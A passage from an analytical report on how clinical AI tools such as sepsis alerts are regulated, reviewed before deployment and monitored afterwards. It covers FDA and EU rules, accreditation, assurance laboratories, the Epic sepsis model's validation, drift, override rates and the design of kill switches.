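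Software changes more often than most devices. A company can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the product, then make those changes without a new application. This partly addresses the concern of Labkoff's group that each retraining creates a new product to assess. A hospital still needs to know when an update arrives, because even an approved change could alter how many alerts its nurses receive.

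### Decision support that escapes review

Much of the software that advises clinicians never goes through any of these routes. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The later version, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is not binding but tells companies what the FDA intends to regulate.

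Software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in the record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
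- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

A sepsis alert fails the last two conditions. The FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. For similar reasons, software is also a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to spot deteriorating patients.

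The FDA's position does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed a particular ward's alert. Toro-Tobon observed that many emergency departments use risk scores developed in-house that no regulator has seen. A committee should therefore ask to see the clearance rather than assume it exists.

A tool that gives only one recommendation normally fails the third condition, but the 2026 guidance also says the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The guidance pairs examples of such tools with similar ones that the agency will still regulate.

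| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA will regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
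| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

Urgency and the type of data explain most of these differences. Both are sensible but imperfect signs of risk, because a wrong antibiotic can be as dangerous when the software worked from the patient's history as when it worked from spectroscopy. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte wrote of the 6 January version that the changes let more products reach the market without premarket review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

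### Can a reviewable basis replace a review?

Under the fourth condition, part of the reason for not vetting a tool is that the clinician can check it. To help companies meet this condition, the FDA recommends that they state who should use the tool and on which patients, what data it needs, how they developed it, and how it performed in studies. The FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data.

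One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still treats it as a device because the clinician can't see which information in the record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the advice. If the developer disclosed all this in a form clinicians could use, the software might no longer need FDA review, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

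That gives companies a good reason to disclose more, and hospital committees could use the information. Disclosure is much weaker protection at the bedside, because in experiments citations and written reasoning did not reliably stop doctors from following wrong advice. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to check whether their product meets the condition, but its guidance does not require them to show that clinicians reject the tool's errors.

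Omissions are even harder to catch. The FDA counts failing to act because no prompt appeared as automation bias, yet its examples of exempt software include programs that produce patient summaries and discharge papers. The hypothetical summary that left out a breathless patient's change of medication might therefore reach a doctor without FDA review. The doctor could check it only by reading the full record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

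The guidance also bases its assumptions about clinicians' time on a tool's intended use. In its examples of exempt tools, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A GP with a full waiting room may not have that time, even for a decision that could wait a week. Only the hospital or practice can check whether the assumption holds.

AEI, a Washington think tank, has published an argument for lighter rules that would exempt tools that give clinicians more information but do not make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. Regulators would look at how software presents its analysis, not how clinicians use it. This would get useful tools to patients sooner, but software that appears only to advise doctors can still lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

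A better test would require developers to show what clinicians do when the tool is wrong. A company could plant errors in a set of cases and report how many its users caught, as the Pakistani trials did. Developers could skip this for tools whose errors have mild consequences. For a tool that recommends antibiotics or cancer drugs, the exercise would cost far less than a clinical trial and would test the assumption behind the exemption.

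### The FDA's proposals on generative AI

Language models fit these categories poorly, because one model can summarise a record, suggest a diagnosis and place an order. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper contains 26 questions and no policy changes, and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches described.

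The paper sorts functions on two scales. The first runs from information that does not direct anyone to act, to advice that does, to supervised action, and finally to fully autonomous action. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Risk rises along both scales, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A draft summary of a healthy patient's visit would rank low on both, while software that ordered fluids for suspected sepsis would rank high. Autonomous functions are already in use in Utah's prescribing pilot.

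This is better than checking only whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, because it also covers what happens if the review fails. Deciding where a tool belongs is still difficult. A tool that drafts orders for a doctor to sign is formally supervised, but it acts almost autonomously if doctors sign every draft within seconds.

The FDA also discusses comparing AI with an average clinician. According to Digital Health Insights, the right comparison might depend on the intended use, and could be between a clinician using the device and the device alone. The AI in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study would pass a comparison with unaided doctors whether it assisted a doctor or worked alone, but it would do better alone. A regulator that considered only accuracy might then favour removing the doctor, even though the study's questions could not test what a doctor learns by examining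 a patient.

The FDA would also need to weigh errors by the harm they cause, and test autonomous use on cases that the tool should hand to a clinician.

According to *GenAI*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, more than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is right about training data and the model's general behaviour, but less convincing about local performance, since the developer doesn't know how many alerts a hospital's night shift can handle.

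The American Medical Association asked the FDA in October for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its members had already adopted policies in June calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Taken with the association's proposals on liability, this amounts to asking that doctors keep the final say while the FDA and developers do more to reduce the errors doctors have to catch.

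Business groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, supports using both scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. If the agency agreed, much decision support software would stay outside the new framework regardless of its scores on the two scales.

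### What cleared devices disclose

A hospital that buys an FDA-cleared device can read a public summary of the evidence. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,105 of these summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. They searched for words such as "fairness", "usability" and "bias", and had seven researchers judge whether each mention came with real evidence. The team also read summaries without any of the words, in case companies had used different terms.

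The researchers looked for six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare. They dropped 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence, so their published percentages describe only the other 519. The right-hand column below includes the dropped summaries and counts them as having no relevant evidence.

| Principle and examples of evidence | Share of 519 summaries | Share of all 1,105 |
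|---|---|---|
| Robustness: stress tests, noisy or missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality: tests at several sites or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability: clinicians' feedback, fit with workflow | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness: results for separate patient groups | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability: logs, data records, continuing checks | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability: highlighted areas, reasons for an output | 3.5% | 1.6% |

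No summary covered all six principles, and only three covered five. Of the 519 summaries, 128 (24.7%) had no evidence for any of the principles. Including the dropped summaries raises that share to about 65%. Newer summaries were no more likely than older ones to cover at least three principles.

A company may have done work that its summary leaves out. The FDA sees a much larger file than the public does, and Salih and colleagues acknowledge that a gap could reflect poor reporting instead of a poor device. They also applied demanding standards, giving a company no credit for usability if it only cited a general engineering standard. The study is therefore useful for judging what a buyer can find out without asking for more, but it provides little evidence about how many cleared devices are unsafe.

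The usability figures matter most for override because a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors needs to know how clinicians use the output. Only about a quarter of the 519 summaries contained evidence on this, and the share fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. The very low figure for explainability matters less because explanations are weak protection against wrong advice.

The share of summaries that reported on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. But Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 cleared devices, which found that the race or ethnicity of patients in the validation data was reported for only 3.6% of them. A committee can ask the company for the missing results before starting a silent trial, and treat a refusal as a reason to test the tool more thoroughly.

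### Notified bodies and the AI Act in the European Union

In Europe, notified bodies rather than a single agency certify medical AI above the lowest risk class. National authorities appoint these organisations to assess devices, and the maker chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. The notified body examines the maker's technical file, clinical evidence and quality system, and can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate that the maker needs for a CE mark.

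Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lowest class that needs a notified body. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert could be in either higher class, depending on how the maker describes its role.

The same regulation limits how much makers can rely on clinicians. Makers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then turn to warnings and training. An instruction to "verify every output" is therefore the weakest form of protection in European law, as it is in the safety engineers' ranking of controls.

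The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical AI that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Dennstädt and colleagues note that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

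These duties would strengthen the position of a nurse like Melissa Beebe. A hospital that appointed her to oversee a sepsis alert but let her believe she could not overrule it would struggle to show that she had authority. But the Act does not specify who must oversee a tool, so a hospital could appoint a consultant for the whole department and leave the nurses who see the alerts with no clearer rights than before.

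The articles also do not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Training did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following planted errors. A system could therefore meet the design rules, and a hospital could appoint trained staff, without anyone knowing how well the oversight works.

Amendments have postponed these duties by a year, to August 2028, for medical devices, and to December 2027 for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, which includes emergency triage. Dennstädt and colleagues had urged hospitals to prepare for August 2026, and cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The delay gives unprepared hospitals more time, but until the duties apply, patients depend on the device rules and whatever oversight their hospital chooses to provide.

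Hospitals that build their own tools can avoid review by a notified body. The device regulation lets them make and use a device in-house if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, the device meets the regulation's safety requirements, and the hospital documents its reasons. The governance committee may then be the only body outside the development team to review the tool before launch.

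### The MHRA, the AI Airlock and the National Commission

The MHRA oversees medical devices in Britain but does not assess most of them before sale. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess higher-risk devices. Britain also accepts many products with a CE mark. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class certify their own products and register them with the MHRA. Britain's older device rules put more software in that class than the EU's do, so some tools reach hospitals without outside assessment. The MHRA can still investigate a device and force it off the market.

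Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 for medical AI. Data protection law gives people some right to human intervention when a significant decision about them is fully automated, but that right doesn't help much when a clinician formally makes the decision. In all other cases, an NHS hospital's clinical safety officer has to decide whether the planned override is a credible control.

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing difficult regulatory questions on real products. Companies work with the regulator and health service specialists to find out what evidence would show that a tool is safe. Taking part does not count as approval, and companies still have to go through the normal route to market. The programme lets the regulator learn how a safeguard performs before writing rules about it. For example, the note-taking tool's safeguard worked in virtual tests but made no significant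 difference in real use, so a rule that accepted the virtual result would have given patients little protection.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare only advises the MHRA and does not vet products itself. Patients and industry gave it opposing views on how strict the rules should be, which leaves the MHRA no easy compromise. If the MHRA acts on the Commission's evidence about local conditions, product approvals will have to include more detail about the circumstances in which a hospital may use the product.

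### Accreditation and certification

The Joint Commission already inspects American hospitals, which gives it influence that a new AI body would lack. Hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet the payment conditions of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In September 2025 the Commission published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

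The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. An inspector could use such guidance to review a hospital's process by checking that it has a committee, tests its tools and records incidents. Two certified hospitals could still run the same sepsis alert with different cut-offs and give their nurses different powers to overrule it.

URAC, another American accreditor, offers separate accreditation to organisations that develop healthcare AI and those that use it. Companies and hospitals can both apply, but accreditation is voluntary and they must pay for it. It can show a buyer that a developer has procedures for testing and monitoring, but not that a particular model, such as one that predicts sepsis, works.

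Certification may help hospitals most by giving their committees a reason to insist on good practice when managers are in a hurry. It could also turn into paperwork if inspectors ask only for a policy on override. They can learn whether staff follow the policy by asking for last month's overrides and a reviewed sample of them.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

Assurance laboratories would test the AI tools directly. Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of them in a 2024 JAMA article, and the Coalition for Health AI planned to certify such laboratories. A developer would submit a model, the laboratory would run it on patient data the developer had never seen, and buyers could read the results.

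The case for outside laboratories is strongest for small hospitals. A silent trial with 50 sepsis cases can't distinguish a tool that catches 67% of cases from one that catches 89%. If a laboratory had 1,000 cases and the tool caught 800, the plausible range would narrow to about 77–82%. The laboratory could also compare patient groups that are too small to study at one hospital, and spare hundreds of committees from repeating the same work.

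The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said the agency can't oversee AI after launch without help from the private sector. The institute recommends adding inspections of devices in use when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* puts repeated local monitoring at the centre of AI regulation. Laboratories could supply some of the staff and methods for this work.

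Opponents object to who would run the laboratories. The coalition's members include large technology companies and leading academic hospitals, some of which develop AI of their own. A start-up might have to pay a competitor to test its model. In 2024, Republican members of Congress told the FDA they were concerned about such conflicts of interest. Developers might also choose the laboratory most likely to give them a good result.

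A laboratory could reduce these problems by publishing its methods and every result, including failures, and by declining to test products that compete with its owner's. A public body could also assign developers to laboratories at random. Without such safeguards, I expect hospitals to treat a laboratory's result much as they treat a developer's own study.

Even an honest laboratory can't use data from a large academic hospital to choose a rural hospital's cut-off, because the two hospitals' patients may differ.

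### One national authority or several layers?

A single national authority would give every hospital the same answer about a tool, and it could employ specialists whom a small hospital could never afford. These advantages help explain why the Australian and Irish juries called for a national regulator. An authority can also demand a developer's confidential data, which a hospital often can't.

But a single authority's mistakes and policy changes apply everywhere. The FDA's January 2026 guidance revision, for example, affected every American hospital at once. A hospital that reviews all clinical AI itself, rather than only what the regulator requires, still has some protection when the regulator loosens its rules.

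The strongest argument for a second, local review is that hospitals differ. They need such different cut-offs for the updated Epic model that no national reviewer could approve a single one. A hospital also knows whether its nurses have time to respond to alerts and whether they believe they are allowed to override them.

Layers of review help less if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator and a hospital each catch 70% of dangerous tools. If their checks are independent, only 9% get past both. But if the hospital trusts the regulator's approval and catches only 30% of the tools the regulator missed, 21% get through. A single authority that caught 80% would do slightly better, letting through 20%. The problem is realistic because a regulator may assume that clinicians will review the output, while the clinicians assume that the regulator has tested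 the tool.

Extra layers of review also stop good tools. If two reviewers each independently refuse 10% of good tools, 19% won't reach patients. Each review also takes time, and hospitals have limited staff for it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to the agency's questions about measuring how AI devices perform in practice. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of resources.

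Neither design is clearly faster. Europe has delayed its oversight duties by a year or more, and the FDA's discussion paper is still a set of questions, while a hospital committee can change its rules at its next meeting. But thousands of committees that each spend months on the same product take more time in total than one regulator that does the common work well.

Every reviewer is open to pressure from people with an interest in approval. Companies lobby regulators and pay notified bodies, hospitals pay their accreditors, and managers who want savings sit on governance committees. Several reviewers with different interests are harder to sway than one, provided at least two of them can block approval. An accreditor or laboratory that can only advise adds information but cannot block approval.

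It is better to divide the work by what each reviewer can know. A national authority should check the training data, accuracy across large patient groups and whether typical users catch errors, and it should collect reports of failures. The hospital should test the tool on its own patients, choose the cut-off and make sure staff have the time and authority to override it. Accreditors can check that the hospital has done this, and laboratories can help hospitals that lack the staff for this work.

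Each approval should also list what the reviewer did not examine. For a sepsis alert, the FDA might write that it had not assessed the effect of a local cut-off or the number of nurses available. The committee would then know which tests remained and could not treat the clearance as a substitute for them.

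## Does review before deployment prevent failures in use?

Nobody has shown whether hospitals that review AI tools before using them harm fewer patients than hospitals that don't. A short local test would probably have caught the best-known failure, the Epic sepsis model. But some faults appear only after launch, when patients, software or staff habits change, so a hospital also needs a way to notice them and turn the tool off.

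### The missing comparison

The most direct evidence would compare deaths, late treatment and needless treatment in hospitals with and without pre-deployment review. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on what happens to clinical AI after development, found only 18 that met its criteria by February 2026. Few of those covered live use, and trials of monitoring systems and governance arrangements were largely absent.

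A randomised trial would be ethical, since many hospitals already use AI without testing it. A funder could offer free outside review to a randomly chosen half of the small hospitals that wanted it. But the trial would have to be very large. If 10% of unreviewed tools cause a serious failure and review halves that rate, researchers would need about 870 tools to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, UW Health's published account of its committee covers nine tools.

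In that account, UW Health rejected one tool before launch and retired two afterwards. The comparison is crude because the retirements may have had nothing to do with safety, and there is no record of any harm the rejected tool would have done.

Studies of preparation indirectly support review. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found reports of smoother integration and more trust in projects that involved front-line clinicians, nurses and IT staff. Neither outcome shows that fewer patients were harmed, and only five of 18 studies reported using a formal implementation framework.

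Regulators' reviews have a similar gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that did not name the device, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

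### How many hospitals test their tools

In a January 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey of American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to MedTech Dive. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. So about a quarter of all hospitals were using the models without a local accuracy test, and more than a third without a local test for bias.

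Testing became more common the next year. The table's first row comes from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from ASTP, the federal office for health IT. The other rows come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and cover only hospitals that use machine learning.

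| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with predictive AI in their records system | 66% | 71% |
| Users that tested all or most models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Users that tested for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Users that monitored models after launch | no figure | 58.1% |

The percentages are based on hospitals' own descriptions of their work, so a hospital could count a quick look at a vendor's dashboard as a test. They also don't show whether anyone rejected a tool because of the result.

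AI use has since grown too fast for testing to keep up easily. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals reported using some form of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI rose from 32% to 77% in a year, and hospitals with any AI reported an average of nine different uses. Some governance teams have only one to three people, who could need a long time to review nine uses.

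Software that writes up consultations was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the survey's questions about local testing as covering predictive AI, so the answers can't show how many hospitals check whether their note-taking software leaves things out.

Whether a hospital tests its predictive AI depends largely on money and expertise. Hospitals with high profit margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally than hospitals relying on their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Poorer hospitals are also less likely to have predictive AI at all. Richwine and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held equal, hospitals in a larger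 system were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent ones. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 points less likely to use it, and hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely.

Simply comparing hospitals that test AI before deployment with hospitals that don't is misleading, because those that test have more money and specialists. Their patients might do better even if the testing had no effect.

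### The Epic sepsis model

When Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, hospitals had to rely largely on the company's own accuracy figures. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model even though independent researchers had published little about its accuracy.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows their results per 1,000 stays at the cut-off they examined.

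| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians had often spotted the cases it caught themselves. Across all the stays, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have needed to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

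A hospital could have discovered this with far fewer than 38,455 stays. A silent trial with 1,000 stays, including 66 cases of sepsis, would have put the model's ranking accuracy between about 56% and 70%, which is below the lowest figure Epic gave. Michigan had 1,000 stays every eight or nine days. Changing the cut-off would not have fixed the problem, because a lower one catches more sepsis only by adding to an already large number of false alarms.

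A careless local test might still have passed it, by giving the model credit for suspicions that doctors had already recorded in their orders.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among four cases of what it calls an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for checking and correcting a tool is unclear or exists only on paper. This may explain why so few hospitals found out about the model's problems. A hospital could assume that a large vendor had validated its product, while the vendor could expect each hospital to check it locally.

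Epic has since released a more accurate second version, but at least 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Review before launch could no longer help their patients because the first version was already in use, so someone had to reconsider the decision to use it.

Later sepsis tools have done better where hospitals checked them. According to *Clinical Domain*, a book chapter on AI in academic medical centres, Cleveland Clinic reported that a newer platform found 46% more sepsis cases than its older tools and cut false alerts tenfold across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The chapter attributes the improvement to local validation before launch and monitoring afterwards. However, the figures are the hospital's own, and the improvement may have come from a better model rather than from the checks.

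### Recalls and unreported incidents

Recalls are a partial public record of devices that passed a regulator's review and then failed. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched FDA recalls to the 950 AI devices the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6%) had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation.

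That pattern suggests more testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. It is weak evidence of how dangerous the devices were, because a recall can be a software correction that leaves the product in use. The count also omits faults that nobody found, and it excludes in-house risk scores and note-taking tools that fall outside the device rules, however badly they perform.

Hospitals' incident reports should fill this gap, but they often don't mention AI. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain that patients often notice harm first but usually can't see that a tool was involved. Staff may not know either, especially if a software update added the AI. For example, a nurse reporting late sepsis treatment may blame a busy shift, and nobody asks why there was no alert.

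Duke Health has added an AI flag to the form its staff already use for safety reports. When someone ticks it, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance programme join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. They record near misses as well as injuries. A hospital that introduces such a flag should expect reports to rise at first, even if its tools have not become worse.

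A single hospital may still see too few incidents to recognise a pattern. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many sites, and Joyce and colleagues say it can identify trends sooner than one hospital could.

### What happens to oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was live. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" at launch.

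The finding does not fully support the conclusion. Researchers usually write about building and testing a tool, and they may finish their paper before routine oversight begins or consider that oversight too dull to describe. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review, found that papers report staff involvement inconsistently and often selectively. UW Health's sub-committees keep meeting after a tool is launched, and 58% of the hospitals using machine learning in 2024 said they monitored it.

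Both findings could be true if data scientists do most of the monitoring. A data scientist can see that alerts have doubled, but a nurse is more likely to know that staff have begun to ignore them. Joyce and colleagues recommend a simple way to collect such observations, for example a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each output. They also recommend keeping the people who oversee a tool separate, where possible, from the team that introduced it.

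### Drift and misleading signals

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after launch because patients, data, practice or the software have changed. It can happen even if nobody changes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes such as new devices, different coding systems and changes in how common a disease is.

Overall accuracy can hide drift. Suppose a sepsis model gives a group of patients a 20% risk. At launch, 20 in every 100 of them develop sepsis, but a year later only 10 do. The model's ranking accuracy may be unchanged because it still places sicker patients above healthier ones, but the risk it gives is now double the true one, and it sends nurses to many more patients who are well. One of the studies in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found this kind of decline. In another, false positives varied with the make of scanner. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*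 warns that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group.

An effective tool can also appear to get worse after launch. In the silent trial invented earlier, 40 of 135 sepsis alerts (30%) were correct. After launch, nurses act on those alerts. If early antibiotics stop 15 of the 40 patients from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, the hospital will record only 25 correct alerts, or 19%. That would breach a rule to suspend the tool when fewer than 20% of its alerts prove correct, even though it had protected 15 people. One study in the same review found that such feedback can make a successful model appear to deteriorate, and that monitoring which allows for this can prevent harmful retraining. A clinician could review a sample of "false" alerts and count the patients whose early treatment was justified.

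The length of the monitoring period also affects how often a hospital suspends a sound tool. If 30% of alerts are truly correct and the tool produces 13 or 14 a day, the share found correct in a daily check would fall below 20% by chance about one day in six. In a monthly check of around 400 alerts, this would almost never happen. But a hospital a tenth of the size would get only 40 alerts a month and would suspend a sound tool about once every year and a half. It could use a longer period, but it would then notice real faults later.

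Hospitals have little research to guide these choices. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline among them gave limited advice on which measures and statistics to use.

### What override rates can show

Staff have to wait for a diagnosis before they can measure a tool's accuracy, but they can see overrides the same day. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists overrides, edits and acceptances as evidence a hospital can gather from a tool whose output clinicians review. But very different behaviour can produce the same override rate, as in this example based on the same 135 alerts.

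| | False alerts dismissed (of 95) | Correct alerts dismissed (of 40) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses examine patients and dismiss only false alerts | 95 | 0 | 70% |
| Nurses dismiss seven in ten alerts without looking | 67 | 28 | 70% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not distinguish the first ward, which is working perfectly, from the second, where staff are ignoring 28 patients with sepsis.

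A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If nurses dismissed only 10% of the alerts, or about 14, they would be acting on at least 81 false alarms. They might be following the software without thinking, or they might fear discipline, as Melissa Beebe did. But if the tool had improved so that 90% of its alerts were right, a 10% override rate would be ideal.

Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If overrides on one ward jump from 70% to 85% in a week, the data feed may have broken, a new version of the tool may have been installed, or an agency nurse may not have had the training. The clinical owner can't identify the cause from the jump alone, but knows where to look. A slow fall is easier to miss and may mean staff are checking less as they come to trust the tool.

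Reviewing a sample of cases helps to interpret these figures, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If a doctor checks 50 randomly chosen dismissals and finds no missed sepsis, the true share of wrong dismissals could still be as high as about 6%, or 17 of the 285 dismissals in a month. The reviewer should also look at patients with sepsis who never had an alert, since the override rate leaves them out.

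Reviewers will learn more if they start with the disagreements between clinicians and the software that could do the most harm. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that clinicians keep their authority to disagree with an output but that high-risk disagreements be visible for review. This works only if clinicians believe the purpose is to test the software. If managers use records of these disagreements to discipline them, clinicians will follow the alerts even when they disagree, and reviewers will no longer see where the software may be wrong.

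### When to suspend a tool

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to set safety thresholds before launch and decide what action each will trigger. Otherwise, the tool's supporters can dismiss each bad result as an exception. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests criteria including a rise in false positives, important missed cases, unacceptable gaps between patient groups and substantial changes in data quality. Its possible responses range from recalibrating the tool to withdrawing it. A hospital could combine these criteria and responses for the sepsis alert as follows.

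| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Alerts appear on the wrong patients' records | Switch off everywhere at once |
| Fewer than 20% of a month's alerts are correct, after review of treated patients | Suspend and recalibrate |
| The tool misses far more sepsis in one patient group | Add checks for that group, or stop relying on the tool for it |
| An untested software version arrives | Return to the old version, or hide the output until a test is complete |

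The responses differ because only some faults can wait for investigation. An alert on the wrong record could lead to treatment for a healthy patient within minutes. A gradual rise in false alarms mostly wastes time, and switching off the tool would also remove its correct alerts.

Protecting nurses' time can be a good reason to suspend even an accurate tool in an emergency, such as the first wave of Covid-19, when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts.

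### Designing the off switch

Before launching a tool, Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders design a kill switch to suspend it, Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. The number of hospitals that do this is unknown, and no study has tested whether it makes patients safer. The practice still makes sense, because before launch a committee can reject a tool that it would be unable to stop.

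The plan has to name someone who has both the authority and the password to disable the tool at any hour. Richwine and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system. If only that company can disable a feature, the contract should specify how quickly it must respond.

Switching off the software can confuse staff. If the screen keeps showing a patient's last score, a nurse may mistake an hours-old number for a current one. If the score disappears, the nurse may think the patient is at low risk. The hospital should clear old scores, display a notice that the tool is off and tell each ward directly.

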